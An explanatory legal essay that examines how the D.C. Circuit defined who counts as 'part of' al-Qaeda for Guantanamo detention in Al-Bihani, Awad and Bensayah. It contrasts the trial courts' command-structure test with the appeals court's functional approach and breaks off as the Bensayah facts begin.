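# Who counts as "part of al-Qaeda": the detention standard in Al-Bihani, Awad and Bensayah

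## The power to detain and the courts that had to define it

In January 2002 the United States began bringing prisoners from its war with al-Qaeda and the Taliban to a naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. It held most of them without criminal charge, on the ground that they belonged to the enemy's forces. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had defined the limits of who could be detained, so the question fell to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. In 2010 that court decided three cases about what it means to belong to those forces, *Al-Bihani v. Obama*, *Awad v. Obama* and *Bensayah v. Obama*. It settled that the government may hold a man who was "part of" al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated force, and that a court should decide this from what he did in relation to the group, whether or not he had a place in its chain of command. One panel added that the international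 laws of war do not limit the power to detain.

The power to detain comes from one sentence in the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), or AUMF, which both houses of Congress passed three days after the attacks of September 11. It allows the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the "nations, organizations, or persons" that he determines "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or that "harbored such organizations or persons". The purpose was to prevent future terrorism by any of them. The sentence does not mention capture, detention or members, and it does not name al-Qaeda or the Taliban.

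A recruit could have reached Afghanistan in the summer of 2001 knowing nothing of the plot, and without having planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks. To hold him as a member, the government would need two inferences that Congress left unstated: that force against an enemy includes detaining him, and that force against an organization extends to the individuals in it.

In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court inferred a power to detain from the AUMF's authorization of force. Yaser Hamdi was an American citizen who, the government alleged, had surrendered in Afghanistan with a Taliban unit and handed over a rifle. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that detaining such fighters for the length of the conflict is "so fundamental and accepted an incident to war" that the AUMF covers it without mentioning it. She also held that a citizen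 in Hamdi's position must be told the factual basis for his detention and get a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. Elsea and Garcia (2014) count Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent as the fifth vote for the detention power in *Judicial Activity Concerning Enemy Combatant Detainees*, a guide for Congress.

O'Connor addressed who could be detained only as far as the case before her required. She observed that the government had never given any court its full criteria for calling someone an "enemy combatant", and in a footnote she left the "permissible bounds of the category" to the lower courts.

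Unlike Hamdi, a citizen imprisoned on American soil, almost everyone at Guantanamo was a foreigner. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Defense Department set up military tribunals after *Hamdi* to decide which of them were enemy combatants. Congress then passed the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which allowed the courts only a limited review of the military's decisions. In *Boumediene*, the justices held by five votes to four that foreigners at Guantanamo have a constitutional right to habeas corpus, a court proceeding in which the government must show a legal ground for holding a prisoner. They struck down the relevant part of the 2006 Act because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boumediene v. Bush*, it did not provide an adequate substitute for habeas corpus. They left the trial judges to decide how much the government had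 to prove and with what kind of evidence.

### How a Guantanamo habeas case runs

The case of Toffiq Al-Bihani, a Yemeni, illustrates the procedure well. He is the brother of Ghaleb Al-Bihani, whose appeal produced the January 2010 decision. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Vigil and Clarke, asked the Supreme Court to hear his case and attached the opinion of the trial judge, Reggie Walton, which sets out each stage with its date.

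Toffiq Al-Bihani filed for habeas in December 2005. Walton put the case on hold in January 2007 because the 2006 Act might have taken away his jurisdiction, and resumed it after *Boumediene*. Meanwhile, the trial judges in Washington chose their colleague Thomas Hogan to coordinate the Guantanamo petitions, and he issued procedures for them in November 2008. The government first files a "return", which sets out its factual and legal grounds for holding the detainee, and the detainee answers in a "traverse". The government filed its return in Al-Bihani's case on 25 November 2008, and he filed his traverse in May 2009. Walton heard the evidence over two days in June 2010 and ruled for the government that September, almost five years after the petition.

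Between the return and the hearing, the two sides argue over which documents the government must hand over. In *Bensayah*, Judge Ginsburg (2010) wrote for the appeals court that the government had to disclose anything that tended "materially to undermine" its own theory, if it was in the material its people had reviewed for the case. Belkacem Bensayah wanted the government to search all reasonably available information. The court refused, though Ginsburg warned that agencies could not evade the rule by filtering out material that helped the detainee before it reached the government's lawyers. To get anything more, the detainee needed the judge's permission and had to explain why his request was narrow and would not unduly burden the government.

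The government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the judge must find its claim more likely true than not. Walton breaks this into steps. The government must first produce enough evidence to justify detention if that evidence went unanswered. The detainee must then produce evidence in reply, and the judge weighs all of it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the detainee wins.

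Preponderance of the evidence is the ordinary standard in civil lawsuits, and it allows a good deal of error in close cases. A judge who puts the chance of membership at 55 per cent must leave the man in prison. If his estimates are sound, he should expect about nine of every twenty such men to be held wrongly. Bensayah's lawyers argued that hostilities "may last a generation or more", and asked for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, or at least clear and convincing evidence.

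The appeals court had already rejected that argument. Judge Janice Rogers Brown (2010), in *Al-Bihani v. Obama*, relied on *Hamdi*, where O'Connor had accepted that the government could present credible evidence and leave even a citizen to rebut it. Brown also reasoned that if courts demanded highly protective procedures, soldiers would have to consider later litigation from the first shot onward. That concern is serious for evidence from a battlefield, but it has less force for a man like Bensayah, whom Bosnian police arrested at home in peacetime conditions.

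In *Hamdi*, the government asked for a "some evidence" test, under which a judge would ask only whether anything in the record could support the government's conclusion. O'Connor rejected that test for a prisoner who had never had a chance to answer the case against him. But the appeals court left open whether a standard below preponderance of the evidence might satisfy the Constitution for the men at Guantanamo, as Walton notes.

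Much of the evidence in these cases is hearsay, a report of what someone said outside court, offered without that person there to answer questions. An ordinary trial excludes a lot of it. In a Guantanamo case, Brown wrote, hearsay "is always admissible", and the judge decides how much weight it deserves. Ghaleb Al-Bihani had objected that his answers under interrogation had passed through an interpreter and then an interrogator's notes. Brown replied that a party's own admissions come into evidence in any American court, translated or not. The interrogator's absence did raise a hearsay problem, but in her view it affected only the weight of the evidence, because the exclusionary rules exist largely to protect juries from unreliable information, and an experienced judge sitting alone does not need that protection.

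This is reasonable up to a point, but a judge who can discount a doubtful report still cannot cross-examine its author. Brown's colleague Stephen Williams thought the panel did not need to rule on any of this. Al-Bihani had conceded facts that made his detention lawful, so in Williams's view the trial judge's fact-finding did not matter.

### One trial court and one appeals court

Every Guantanamo petition went to the same federal trial court in Washington and, on appeal, to the same appeals court. In a separate opinion in *Al-Bihani*, Brown wrote that judge-made law improves through small steps and later correction, which takes many cases, many courts and plenty of time. The Guantanamo litigation involved a limited number of prisoners and only these two courts, and it was taking place during a war. She thought this was a poor way to make law and would have preferred Congress to write the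 rules.

The arrangement gave the appeals court unusual weight, because no other circuit would hear a Guantanamo case and disagree with it. Only the Supreme Court could correct it, and in 2011 the justices declined to review either *Al-Bihani* or *Awad*, according to the list of rulings in Elsea and Garcia.

Ginsburg explains that whether a man did what the government alleges is a question of fact, on which the appeals court accepts the trial judge's finding unless it is clearly wrong. Whether that conduct makes him detainable is a question of law, which the appeals court decides without deferring to the trial judge. For example, a trial judge decides whether a man stayed at a certain guesthouse, but the appeals court decides for itself whether staying there, along with whatever else he did, can make him "part of" al-Qaeda.

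### From "enemy combatant" to "part of, or substantially supported"

With so little guidance, the judges worked from the government's definition, which kept changing. In 2011 remarks that Vigil and Clarke quote, Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the trial court, complained that Congress had given no guidance, that President Bush had given four different definitions, and that President Obama had then changed "two words".

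In *Hamdi* the government defined an enemy combatant as someone who was "part of or supporting forces hostile to the United States or coalition partners" and who also "engaged in an armed conflict against the United States". O'Connor approved detention for people who met both conditions. By 2008 the trial judge in Bensayah's case was using a different definition, which Ginsburg quotes. It covered anyone who was "part of or supporting" the Taliban, al-Qaeda or an associated force, so long as that force was fighting the United States or its allies.

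Under the 2004 definition, the man himself had to have engaged in the conflict. Under the 2008 definition, it was enough that he was part of, or supported, forces that had. The 2008 text also mentioned people who had committed a belligerent act, but as an example of who was included rather than as a condition. For someone who never fired a shot, this change matters far more than Lamberth's two words.

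The Obama administration set out its version of the standard on 13 March 2009, in a memorandum that Justice Department lawyers filed with the trial court and that Vigil and Clarke reprint in their appendix. Part of it follows the AUMF: the President may detain people who planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or who harboured those responsible. The rest covers people who "were part of, or substantially supported, Taliban or al-Qaida forces or associated forces" engaged in hostilities against the United States or its coalition partners.

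The government had dropped the phrase "enemy combatant" and the claim that the President could detain these men under his own constitutional power as commander in chief. It now relied on the AUMF alone. It had also added the word "substantially", and its lawyers explained that they did not claim power to hold people at Guantanamo for "unwitting or insignificant support". But they declined to say in the abstract how much support was substantial, or what made a force an associated one. The courts would have to decide both questions on the facts of each case.

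The lawyers said more about membership. In a war between states, an army may capture an enemy soldier and hold him whether or not he has fought, and they reasoned that the same should apply to al-Qaeda's members. Detainees had argued that fighters outside a state's army are legally civilians, whom the United States could hold only for taking a direct part in hostilities. The lawyers answered that such a rule would reward an enemy for disguising its forces as civilians.

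The comparison is hard to apply because soldiers are easy to identify, while al-Qaeda, as the lawyers conceded, does not "issue membership cards or uniforms". They therefore proposed that membership could depend on a "formal or functional analysis of the individual's role". An oath of loyalty would be formal evidence. Functional evidence might include taking up a position with enemy forces or training with al-Qaeda, which a stay at a safehouse for recruits could help to show. A judge would consider all the circumstances together. The lawyers also suggested that someone who gave al-Qaeda substantial support far from Afghanistan might count, on a functional analysis, as part of al-Qaeda itself, which makes it rather hard to distinguish a member from a supporter. The government's filing thus contained the functional approach more than a year before the appeals court adopted it in 2010.

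Congress eventually acted too. In December 2011 it passed a provision that, according to Elsea and Garcia, largely aimed to codify the detention power as the executive and the appeals court in Washington already understood it. By then the court had done the defining, and three of its decisions from the first half of 2010 laid the ground:

- *Al-Bihani v. Obama*, 5 January 2010: the court upheld the detention of a man who had cooked for a brigade allied with the Taliban.
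- *Awad v. Obama*, 2 June 2010: the court upheld Awad's detention and held that the government can prove membership without showing a place in the "command structure".
- *Bensayah v. Obama*, 28 June 2010: the court adopted the functional test, found the evidence against Bensayah insufficient and sent his case back to the trial judge.

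## Membership as a place in the chain of command

For about a year before those decisions, the trial judges in Washington used a narrower test. They counted a man as "part of" al-Qaeda if he had a place in its command structure, which in practice meant that he took orders from the group and carried them out. Judge Walton set out this test on 22 April in *Gherebi v. Obama* (2009), a U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia opinion covering more than a dozen petitions. Less than a month later, in *Hamlily v. Obama* (2009), his colleague John Bates gave it the wording that most of the other judges came to use. Both judges were responding to the government's memorandum of 13 March.

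### Walton and the laws of war

Majid Khan, one of the detainees before Walton, argued that the military had no power to hold people in al-Qaeda. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, the main treaties on the treatment of people in war, distinguish wars between states from other armed conflicts, such as civil wars. They regulate the holding of prisoners in great detail for wars between states, but for other conflicts they contain little more than a single article, Common Article 3, which gives nobody a power to detain. The Supreme Court had applied that article to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Khan concluded that the United States therefore had to charge him in a civilian court or release him.

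Walton thought Khan misread the treaties, which limit what a state may do to its enemies. A state does not need a treaty's permission to do what no treaty forbids. The power to detain came from the AUMF, because an army that may lawfully shoot at an enemy may also capture him, and may no longer kill him once he surrenders. Under Khan's reading, American soldiers could have killed Osama bin Laden but not detained him.

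This is also why the laws of war still mattered to Walton, although the power to detain came from Congress. If those laws restrict how the President may use that power, a judge has to know whom they protect.

The other detainees claimed that protection as civilians who had taken no direct part in hostilities. They argued that under the Third Geneva Convention a lawful combatant must belong to a state's armed forces or to a militia that meets certain conditions, and that al-Qaeda's members do not qualify. On this view, the army could not detain a man who had trained for months but had not yet fought.

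Walton conceded that under the rules for wars between states the detainees would appear to be civilians. But those rules did not govern this conflict, and Common Article 3, which did, has no category of combatant. It protects people who take "no active part in the hostilities", including fighters who have surrendered. Walton reasoned that if a member stops taking an active part by laying down his arms, a member who has not laid them down must be taking an active part, whatever he is doing that day. And since surrendered members are only some of the people the article protects, it must also protect people who never belonged to an armed force, the civilians. He concluded that in this sort of conflict too, the enemy's side contains both members and civilians, and the army may hold the members at any time.

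Walton found the same division in Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in civil wars. The United States had not ratified it, but he used it as a guide. He thought that singling out civilians for protection would make little sense if everyone on the rebel side were already a civilian.

Walton then had to decide who belonged to the armed forces of a group without uniforms. He used the rules for state armies as a template, though he knew al-Qaeda could not satisfy them literally. Under those rules, an armed force is an organized body with a command responsible for its subordinates. He also drew on a 2005 article in which the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith argued that terrorist organizations have command structures too, "however diffuse", and that people who receive and execute orders within them are analogous to combatants. Walton concluded that a member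 was someone with a structured role in the hierarchy, and that the key question was whether that person took orders from the enemy's "combat apparatus".

Walton's standard excluded sympathizers, propagandists and financiers who had no involvement with the command structure. He allowed that they might be members of al-Qaeda "in an abstract sense", but they were not part of its armed forces, so the military could hold them only if they took a direct part in the fighting. He also excluded an al-Qaeda doctor or cleric, and a father who shelters his fighter son out of family loyalty, if none of them had a role in the chain of command.

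Someone whose job was to house, feed or transport al-Qaeda's fighters counted as a member even if he did not fight. The legal scholar J. K. Kleffner had argued that an army should be free to attack only the members who fight. Walton answered that a cook who has trained at an al-Qaeda camp and sworn allegiance to bin Laden can take up a combat role at any time, and is "no less dangerous than his comrade guarding the camp entrance".

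The cook counts as part of al-Qaeda and the doctor does not only because Walton, in his proviso, imagined that the cook was under orders and the doctor was not. Their work doesn't otherwise separate them, since both keep fighters going and a doctor can learn to shoot. A doctor who treated the wounded because a commander had posted him to the camp would presumably count as well.

Walton adopted the government's whole standard, including the words "substantially supported". But he read those words to cover only people who were members of the enemy's armed forces when they were captured, so the words added nothing to the standard.

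### Bates's version

Detainees argued before Bates that detention for membership was based on a man's status rather than his conduct. He replied that the laws of war traditionally base detention on status, with individual conduct as a secondary ground. Unlike Walton, he refused to accept support in any form as a separate ground for detention. After that, most cases had to be decided on the words "part of".

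He declined to give a full list of criteria for them. The key inquiry, he wrote, was whether the individual "functions or participates within or under the command structure of the organization", meaning whether the individual "receives and executes orders or directions". Whether a detainee called himself a member might matter in some cases but would not settle the question. The detainee also had to know what he was doing, since the government had conceded that it could not hold someone who became part of al-Qaeda's apparatus unwittingly.

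Much of Bates's test was already functional. He wrote that his approach would be "more functional than formal" because there were no settled criteria for belonging to a group like al-Qaeda. He described his factors as non-exclusive and promised to decide case by case. Evidence of support still counted towards membership. He thought a court might even find that a man who did not identify himself as a member was part of the organization if he "rendered frequent substantive assistance to al Qaeda, whether operational, financial or otherwise".

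Bates offered this as an alternative to doing tasks within the command structure. Read literally, *Hamlily* might therefore count a regular financier who took no orders as a member, though Walton had named financiers among those he meant to exclude. The two judges also described the command differently. A propagandist who worked full time under al-Qaeda's head of media would take orders from the organization, which was enough under Bates's wording. But he would hardly be taking orders from its combat apparatus, as Walton required. Neither judge analyzed such a case.

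### The argument for the test and the objections to it

Without the treaty citations, the argument for the test has three premises:

1. What makes a group an armed force is command, so its members are the people under that command.
2. A person outside the command is a civilian, however warmly he supports the cause.
3. The military may hold a civilian only on narrower grounds, chiefly for taking a direct part in hostilities.

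It follows that the government must either place a man under al-Qaeda's command or prove one of the narrower grounds against him.

The treaty rule that Walton borrowed sensibly uses command to decide when a *group* counts as an armed force. It does not follow that an individual belongs to the group only if he has received and carried out an order, though doing so is excellent evidence that he belongs. A soldier belongs to his army from the day he enlists, even on days when nobody gives him orders. A recruit who has sworn an oath to al-Qaeda and is waiting for his first assignment seems to belong in the same way, so taking orders is doubtful as a definition of membership.

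Al-Qaeda's loose and little-known structure made the difficulty worse. Its members used aliases to conceal their identities, according to a Defense Intelligence Agency document that Judge Henry Kennedy cites in the trial court's *Abdah v. Obama*, discussed below. The government could seldom show who had ordered whom to do what. Strictly requiring proof of orders would therefore reward the group for its secrecy, much as the government said the detainees' theory would reward fighters for blending in with civilians.

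A judge can infer from a detainee's training that he took orders, since nobody gets through weeks of weapons training without an instructor telling him what to do. But if training proves orders and orders prove membership, the judge could infer membership directly from the training. The command structure then becomes one more piece of evidence, and the test differs little from the functional one that the appeals court put in its place.

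Both sides objected to the idea that everyone outside the command is a civilian. The detainees thought that the people inside it were civilians too. Walton's answer from Common Article 3 is defensible, but it depends heavily on one phrase. He supported it with customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, citing a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Bates reached the same result but wrote that "candidly" no customary law existed on the point. He cited Jean-Marie Henckaerts, an editor of the study Walton had used, who thought it unclear whether members of armed opposition groups are lawful targets as members or civilians who lose their protection when they fight. Some case law did support Bates, since the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had defined a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces or an organized military group.

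The government thought the civilian category was too large. At the hearing before Bates, its lawyers said they also wanted the detention authority to cover people who were "not technically part of al-Qaeda" but had a meaningful connection to it, for example through financing. The argument has some force. The laws of war spare the taxpayers who fund a state's army, but al-Qaeda had no population to tax, and a man who regularly paid for its operations looks more like a quartermaster than a taxpayer. Bates acknowledged that the idea might be attractive as policy and could be the basis for new legislation, but he found no support for it in existing law.

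Another problem with the premise about narrower grounds is that nobody agreed how narrow they were. The detainees' brief defined direct participation as immediate action on the battlefield that causes the harm directly. Their own expert, Gary Solis, would have counted senior leaders and weapons makers as taking part continually. Walton wrote that, if forced to use the concept, he would have stretched it to treat every member of the enemy's armed forces as taking a direct part at all times. In a footnote he admitted that his own standard was "not so different" from the one Solis proposed. Because direct participation could be defined so broadly, classing a man as a civilian may not protect him much.

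This reasoning also assumes that the laws of war limit the President's power, which the panel in *Al-Bihani* denied in January 2010. The practical case for the test does not depend on that assumption. Bates, following Walton, insisted that merely sympathizing or associating with an enemy organization does not make someone a member. The test gives a judge evidence of orders to look for, beyond evidence of whom a man associated with.

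### Four men under the test

Judge James Robertson wrote in the trial court's decision in *Awad v. Obama* that "many if not most" of his colleagues had followed Bates, and he did the same. The judges who followed Bates reached different results.

In December 2009, in the trial court case *Hatim v. Bush*, Judge Ricardo Urbina granted the petition of Saeed Hatim, a Yemeni who had been at Guantanamo for over seven years. The government suspected Hatim of acting as part of al-Qaeda's apparatus in Afghanistan. Urbina relied partly on evidence that Hatim had left al-Farouq, an al-Qaeda training camp, early and so had severed any relationship he had with the group.

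Musa'ab al-Madhwani, also from Yemen, lost his case. In *Anam v. Obama*, the January 2010 opinion explaining his ruling, Judge Hogan refused to rely on what Madhwani had told interrogators, because coercion had tainted it. But Madhwani had later told military review panels that he had trained at an al-Qaeda camp and stayed in the group's guesthouses, and he had remained with al-Qaeda members until his capture in Karachi in 2002. Hogan found this enough to show that he was part of al-Qaeda.

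Uthman Abdul Rahim Mohammed Uthman, a third Yemeni, won before Kennedy in early 2010. The government's main claim was that he had been a bodyguard for bin Laden, and its most important witnesses were two other detainees. Kennedy refused to credit them, because the government had not rebutted evidence that both men had recently suffered torture. He did accept five facts:

- Uthman had studied at a school where other men were recruited for al-Qaeda.
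- A supporter of jihad had given him money for the journey to Afghanistan.
- He had taken a route that al-Qaeda's recruits also took.
- Witnesses had seen him at two al-Qaeda guesthouses.
- He had been with al-Qaeda members near Tora Bora, a cave complex where the group made a last stand in December 2001, after the battle there.

These facts were consistent with membership, Kennedy concluded, but even together they did not prove that Uthman had received and executed orders.

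The *Al-Bihani* panel had already remarked that visits to al-Qaeda guesthouses would seem to justify detention "overwhelmingly, if not definitively". Kennedy treated this as dictum, a statement not needed to decide the case and so not binding on him. He also cited evidence that young Yemenis commonly use guesthouses abroad because they are cheap and safe.

The torture evidence removed the worst allegations against Uthman, but the test still affected how Kennedy weighed the remaining evidence. If he had asked only whether a man who used al-Qaeda's route and houses and kept company with its members was more likely than not a member himself, the five facts pointing to membership would have looked much stronger.

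The test mattered even more in Mohamedou Ould Salahi's case, because nobody disputed that he had once been a member. He had trained at al-Farouq, sworn loyalty to al-Qaeda in 1991 and, the next year, fought Afghanistan's communist government with one of the group's mortar batteries. He said that he had then left. In *Salahi v. Obama* (2010), Robertson, the trial judge, required the government to prove that Salahi was in the command structure when he came into custody in November 2001, but not that he had done anything for the group after the September 11 attacks. Otherwise, he noted, the government could not detain even a proven "sleeper agent". He also refused to make Salahi prove a formal break with al-Qaeda, because the group Salahi had joined was "very different" from the one that later turned against the United States.

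Salahi had many later contacts with people linked to al-Qaeda. In 1997 he sent a fax to an al-Qaeda operative on behalf of would-be fighters, and in 1999 he put up three men in Germany for a night, one of them Ramzi bin al-Shibh, who became a go-between for the September 11 hijackers. He also twice transferred about $4,000 for his cousin Abu Hafs, an adviser to bin Laden. Robertson accepted that Salahi was a sympathizer who had given al-Qaeda some support. But the support was sporadic and had stopped by the time of his capture, and the government had not shown that he gave any of it within the command structure.

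Salahi had sworn an oath, the kind of formal proof that the government's memorandum gave as an example. He still won, because the oath was ten years old and nobody could show that he was acting on orders. By the same reasoning, a cook who had sworn no oath but took daily instructions from a camp commander would have lost.

These rulings did not lead to the release of either Salahi or Uthman from Guantanamo. The appeals court vacated Salahi's release order (*Salahi v. Obama*, FindLaw), and Kennedy denied Uthman's petition in April 2011 on that court's instructions (*Abdah v. Bush*, 2011).

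## Membership judged by conduct: the cook, the hospital and the false passports

In *Al-Bihani*, the appeals court did not need to choose between the command structure test and a broader one, because the detainee had obeyed orders and would probably have lost under either. The court rejected the command structure test in *Awad* and set out its replacement in *Bensayah*.

### The brigade cook

Ghaleb Al-Bihani was living in Saudi Arabia in the first half of 2001 when a local sheikh issued him a religious challenge. In response, he travelled through Pakistan to Afghanistan to defend the Taliban against the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition. Brown recounts that he accompanied and served the 55th Arab Brigade, a paramilitary unit allied with the Taliban that had al-Qaeda members in its command structure. He worked as its cook and carried a brigade-issued weapon but never fired it in combat.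 American-led bombing drove the brigade from the front lines in October 2001. Al-Bihani retreated with it and, under orders, surrendered with it to the Northern Alliance, which handed him to American forces in early 2002.

He did not dispute any of this, but he denied the government's claims that he had stayed at al-Qaeda guesthouses on the way (he said they were the Taliban's) and had trained at two al-Qaeda camps. In *Al Bihani v. Bush*, the trial judge, Leon (2009), denied his petition. Leon set aside what Al-Bihani had told interrogators about the camps, because Al-Bihani had later retracted it, but accepted the evidence of the guesthouses and of his service with the brigade. He treated that service as support for the enemy. *How Cooking For The Taliban Gets You Life In Guantánamo*, by the journalist Worthington, quotes him as ruling that helping to prepare the unit's meals was "more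 than sufficient". Leon also cited Napoleon's remark that an army marches on its stomach.

After that, many people understood the case as being about cooking. CBS News' *Judge OKs Holding Taliban Cook At Gitmo* reported that Leon had found kitchen work reason enough to hold him. The Long War Journal's *the jihadi brothers* (2009) objected that there was "much more" to Leon's decision and to Al-Bihani's story than a "mere cook". On appeal, Brown made little use of the disputed evidence. She wrote that she did not need to rely on the camps or the guesthouses, and she inferred membership from four things that Al-Bihani acknowledged:

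- He accompanied the brigade on the battlefield.
- He carried a weapon that the brigade had issued.
- He cooked for the unit.
- He retreated and surrendered under the brigade's orders.

Brown took these acts as strong evidence that he belonged to the brigade, "in the absence of an official membership card". She mentioned orders only for the last of them, the retreat and surrender. To justify detaining him for that membership, she also needed to show that the brigade itself was a force the United States could fight.

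Al-Bihani's lawyers described him as a cook's assistant near the front lines who was in effect a civilian contractor. They cited guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross which, as they read it, treats people who accompany armed forces and provide food as civilians. Al-Bihani admitted what he had done but disputed that it made him part of the brigade, so the judges still had to decide whether it did. Georgetown Law's *Al Bihani v. Obama (D.C. Cir. Jan. 5, 2010)* (2010), a summary published the same day as the ruling, incorrectly describes him as conceding that he had been part of the brigade.

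A contractor might well have cooked for the brigade and traveled with it, and he would probably have fled the bombing in the same direction. The weapon is harder to explain, although a civilian working near a front line might want one for protection. Surrendering on the brigade's orders is stronger evidence, because it suggests that Al-Bihani was under the same discipline as the men he fed. Each act leaves room for doubt, but an innocent explanation has to account for all four, and for why a man who had come to Afghanistan to defend the Taliban would work only as a hired cook for a unit that was defending them.

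Brown's colleague Williams agreed that Al-Bihani belonged in detention, but for slightly different reasons. He thought "part of" and "supported" were both "highly elastic" terms that could cover anything from core membership to "vague affiliation and cheerleading". He also thought they overlapped, since he found it hard to imagine proving that someone belonged to an informal armed group without also proving that he had significantly supported it. That is right for most members, but not for a sleeper agent who has joined and done nothing yet, the case Robertson had worried about in *Salahi*.

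Williams did not try to separate the two terms in Al-Bihani's case. He thought it enough that Al-Bihani, by cooking and carrying arms near the front, had become "sufficiently enmeshed with the brigade". He wrote that it would be "senseless" to let the President use force against the brigade's fighters but not against "the armed people who enabled them to fight". This argument depends a good deal on the word "armed". It is persuasive about a cook with a rifle at the front, but would be much less so about an unarmed baker in Kabul who sold the brigade its bread, even though he too enabled the fighting.

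None of this decided whether membership requires taking orders. Al-Bihani had followed orders at critical moments, and Walton had already said that a trained and sworn al-Qaeda cook was a member. Brown wrote that the court had "no occasion here to explore the outer bounds" of what proves support or membership.

### The siege at Mirwais Hospital

Adham Awad, a Yemeni of about 19, arrived in Kandahar in mid-September 2001. An air raid that autumn injured him so badly that he lost his right leg, and he went to the city's Mirwais Hospital for treatment.

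According to Chief Judge Sentelle's opinion in *Adham Awad v. Barack Obama* (2010), about nine injured al-Qaeda fighters entered the hospital around 7 December, barricaded themselves on the second floor and threatened to kill everyone in the building. Afghan and allied forces besieged them for almost two months, while the rest of the hospital went on treating patients. Only two people left the barricaded area alive. Afghan forces tricked one of them, Majeed al Joudi, into coming out and captured him. Later in December the fighters handed over the other, a man with an amputated leg who turned out to be Awad. One fighter died from his own grenade in early January while trying to escape, and the besieging forces killed the rest when they retook the floor at the end of the month.

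The government had to show that Awad had joined these men. Its evidence came from several places:

- **Awad's own statements.** He told interrogators at different times that he had gone to Afghanistan "to become a fighter", to visit an Islamic nation and get weapons training, and to "join the fight".
- **Al Joudi's identification.** After his capture, al Joudi gave interrogators the names and descriptions of eight al-Qaeda fighters he had seen in the hospital. One was "Abu Wakaas", a 28-year-old Yemeni whose right leg had been amputated.
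- **A list from a training camp.** American and allied forces had found a hundred-page undated document at Tarnak Farms, an al-Qaeda camp. It contained notes on weapons and a list of names, on which "Abu Waqas" appeared twice, once crossed out. Awad had used that name. Five of al Joudi's names, including Awad's, were on the list.
- **Newspaper reports.** A witness to the handover told a reporter that the fighters had called Awad "our friend" and explained that they could no longer take care of him.

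Awad said he had come to fight but never managed to join the fighting. He said an air strike hit him while he was walking through a market, and that he went to the hospital for care and somehow ended up behind the barricade. He denied ever becoming part of al-Qaeda.

Sentelle relied heavily on Awad's concession that the "insurgents" had surrendered him. He reasoned that the fighters could not have surrendered Awad unless he was behind the barricade, because otherwise he could have left. This is good reasoning about where Awad was, but it is weaker on whether he had joined the fighters, since a patient with one leg could not easily walk out past armed men who were threatening to kill everyone in the building.

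The date of Awad's arrival affects how likely the innocent explanation is. Robertson, the trial judge, had found that Awad reached the hospital on about 1 November, some five weeks before the fighters. The government disputed the date, and Sentelle called it immaterial because Awad could have joined the fighters whether he had been there for a month or a day. That is true, but if he was already a patient when they arrived, it is easier to believe that he was caught behind their barricade.

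The case for joining therefore rested mainly on al Joudi and the list. Awad pointed out that interrogators thought al Joudi was lying when he denied belonging to al-Qaeda. Sentelle replied that a judge may believe part of what a witness says, and that al Joudi had a motive to lie about himself but not necessarily about others. A prisoner might also name other men to please his interrogators, and al Joudi had Awad's age wrong by about nine years. The list removes most of this worry, because al Joudi had no obvious way of inventing five names that would match a document from an al-Qaeda camp.

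Robertson had refused to infer from the same list that Awad had trained at Tarnak Farms, because nobody knew the list's purpose or date. Awad thought this made the list useless as evidence of anything. Sentelle sensibly disagreed, since a list can confirm that a witness knew the right names even if it is a poor record of who attended the course.

The two courts reached the same result but viewed the evidence very differently. Robertson called the case against Awad "gossamer thin" and, as Worthington (2009) quotes him in *No Escape From Guantánamo*, added that the evidence was "fit only for these unique proceedings". He nonetheless found it more likely than not that Awad knew the fighters, had joined them in the barricade and had been part of al-Qaeda "for some period of time". Sentelle thought the evidence "so strong" that it made no difference how closely the appeals court reviewed Robertson's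 conclusion. Under a preponderance standard, a party with thin evidence can win if the other side has even less, and Awad offered little besides his own denials. Worthington thought another trial judge might well have ruled the other way.

#### Intent to fight

The government acknowledged that an intention to fight does not by itself make someone "part of" al-Qaeda. The concession matters because without it the government could hold any volunteer who had set out for Afghanistan but never reached the fighting. But Sentelle called Awad's intention "compelling evidence" when it accompanied conduct consistent with carrying it out.

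Intent helps a judge interpret ambiguous conduct. Suppose the fighters had found two wounded men on the second floor, one who had come to Afghanistan to fight Americans and one who had come to visit an uncle, and both had stayed behind the barricade. A judge could reasonably think that the first had joined the fighters and the second was stuck there, even though outwardly they had done the same thing.

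#### What is sufficient and what is necessary

Awad also argued that the trial judge had to find specifically that he was in al-Qaeda's command structure. Sentelle answered that the AUMF does not mention a command structure, and that Awad had confused a sufficient condition with a necessary one.

Sentelle held that proving a detainee had a place in al-Qaeda's command structure is sufficient to show that he was part of al-Qaeda, but not necessary. Similarly, being a serving colonel is sufficient for being in the army but not necessary, since privates are in the army too. If the government cannot prove that a detainee had a place in the command structure, other evidence may still show that he was part of al-Qaeda.

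He gave the example of a group of men who shoot at American forces in Afghanistan, are captured by them, and identify themselves as members of al-Qaeda. He wrote that it would be "immaterial" whether they were part of the command structure. Awad had become part of al-Qaeda by joining the fighters behind the barricade, and that satisfied the AUMF. In Madhwani's case, the D.C. Circuit (2011) later described *Awad* as having rejected the trial judges' formulation as "unduly narrow".

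The textual argument is not very strong. The AUMF does not mention members either, so its silence cannot settle what counts as membership.

The example is better, though rather easy. Walton would have let the army hold those men even if they were civilians, because by shooting at American soldiers they were taking a direct part in the fighting. To test whether membership alone is enough, suppose the soldiers had found the same men unarmed and asleep in a farmhouse, and the men had said they belonged to al-Qaeda. It still seems right to call them members, even with no evidence about who gave them orders, so Sentelle's conclusion survives. But the only evidence of membership is now what the men say about themselves, which Bates had thought might matter in some cases but would not settle the question. Sentelle did not discuss how much such statements should count on their own.

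### The false passports

Police in Bosnia arrested Belkacem Bensayah, an Algerian, on immigration charges in late 2001, far from any battlefield. The authorities suspected him and five other Algerians of plotting to attack the American embassy in Sarajevo. After a three-month investigation, the authorities did not have enough evidence to keep holding the men, and a Bosnian court ordered their release. The six men instead passed into American custody and reached Guantanamo in January 2002.

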